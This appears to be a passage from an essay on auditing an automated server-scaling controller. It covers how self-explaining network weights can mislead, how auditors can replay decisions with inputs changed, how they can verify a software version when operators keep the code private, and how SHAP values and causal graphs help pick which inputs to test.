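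Networks that make identical decisions can have different weights. In the variant of the server controller that adds six servers only when a surge and a backlog occur together, one network could give the surge a weight of 6 whenever there is a backlog, and always give the backlog a weight of 0. Another could do the reverse. Both propose the same number of servers in every situation, but today the first network's weights attribute all six extra servers to the surge, and the second's attribute them to the backlog. The weights also don't show what would happen if an input changed. With the first network, setting the backlog to 0 removes six servers even though the backlog's weight is 0, because the weight on the surge changes too. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the network that chooses the weights remains opaque.

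The paper checked its explanations by averaging them over many decisions and comparing the averages with the results of three post-hoc methods. They correlated strongly with two of the methods, but weakly at best with the third, a version of SHAP. The agreement with one of the first two is weak evidence, because that method multiplies each input by the model's slope, which is nearly the same as multiplying input by weight when the weights change slowly. The comparison also excluded actions that the simulator had not carried out because the phone was out of range. An auditor would want to keep those cases, since the proposed and executed actions differed.

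### Unreadable records and closed doors

Two objections apply even to an operator with perfect logs. The first is that a complete record can still be unintelligible. The auditor may have every input and all million of the network's weights, and reproduce the 16 servers exactly, without knowing why the network proposed them. Replay still lets her answer particular questions without understanding the weights, much as a doctor can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how. If she needs a general account of the controller's behaviour, she may have to ask for a simpler controller.

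The other objection is that operators may refuse access. The software may belong to a supplier, the logs may reveal customers' activity, and a copy of the controller could help an attacker find its weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that "authorised parties" should be able to reconstruct and verify the decisions of autonomous software. For an infrastructure operator, a contract or a regulator would have to specify who those parties are.

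The auditor could write the questions and watch the operator's staff run them, without being given the software, provided she can confirm that they are using version 4.2. To let her check this, the operator could deposit a hash of each version with an outsider when it goes into service. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* describes a stronger arrangement for other calculations, in which secure hardware or a cryptographic proof shows that a result came from a registered piece of code. In principle, an operator could use it to prove that version 4.2 proposes 14 servers without the backlog, while keeping the formula secret. Such proofs can take a lot of computation for large networks. If the operator refuses all of these options, the auditor has only a written account that she can't test.

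### Choosing the questions

SHAP values and causal graphs can still help an auditor decide which inputs to change when questioning the controller. A controller with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs, and she may not have time to test every pair. In the server example, SHAP gives the surge and the backlog a value of 1 each for the executed action, although removing either one alone changes nothing. That mismatch suggests running the controller with both removed, which gives 10 servers.

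A causal graph shows which readings should change together. If it has an arrow from the surge to the backlog, an auditor testing a day without a surge should consider setting both readings to 0. The arrow may be wrong, so she should report the result with the backlog and without it.

She shouldn't use either tool to narrow the list too far, because an input with a SHAP value of 0 can still have determined the output, and a plant graph may not include the power cap. It helps to add a few inputs chosen at random, and to rerun the decision once for each rule that applied, with that rule removed.
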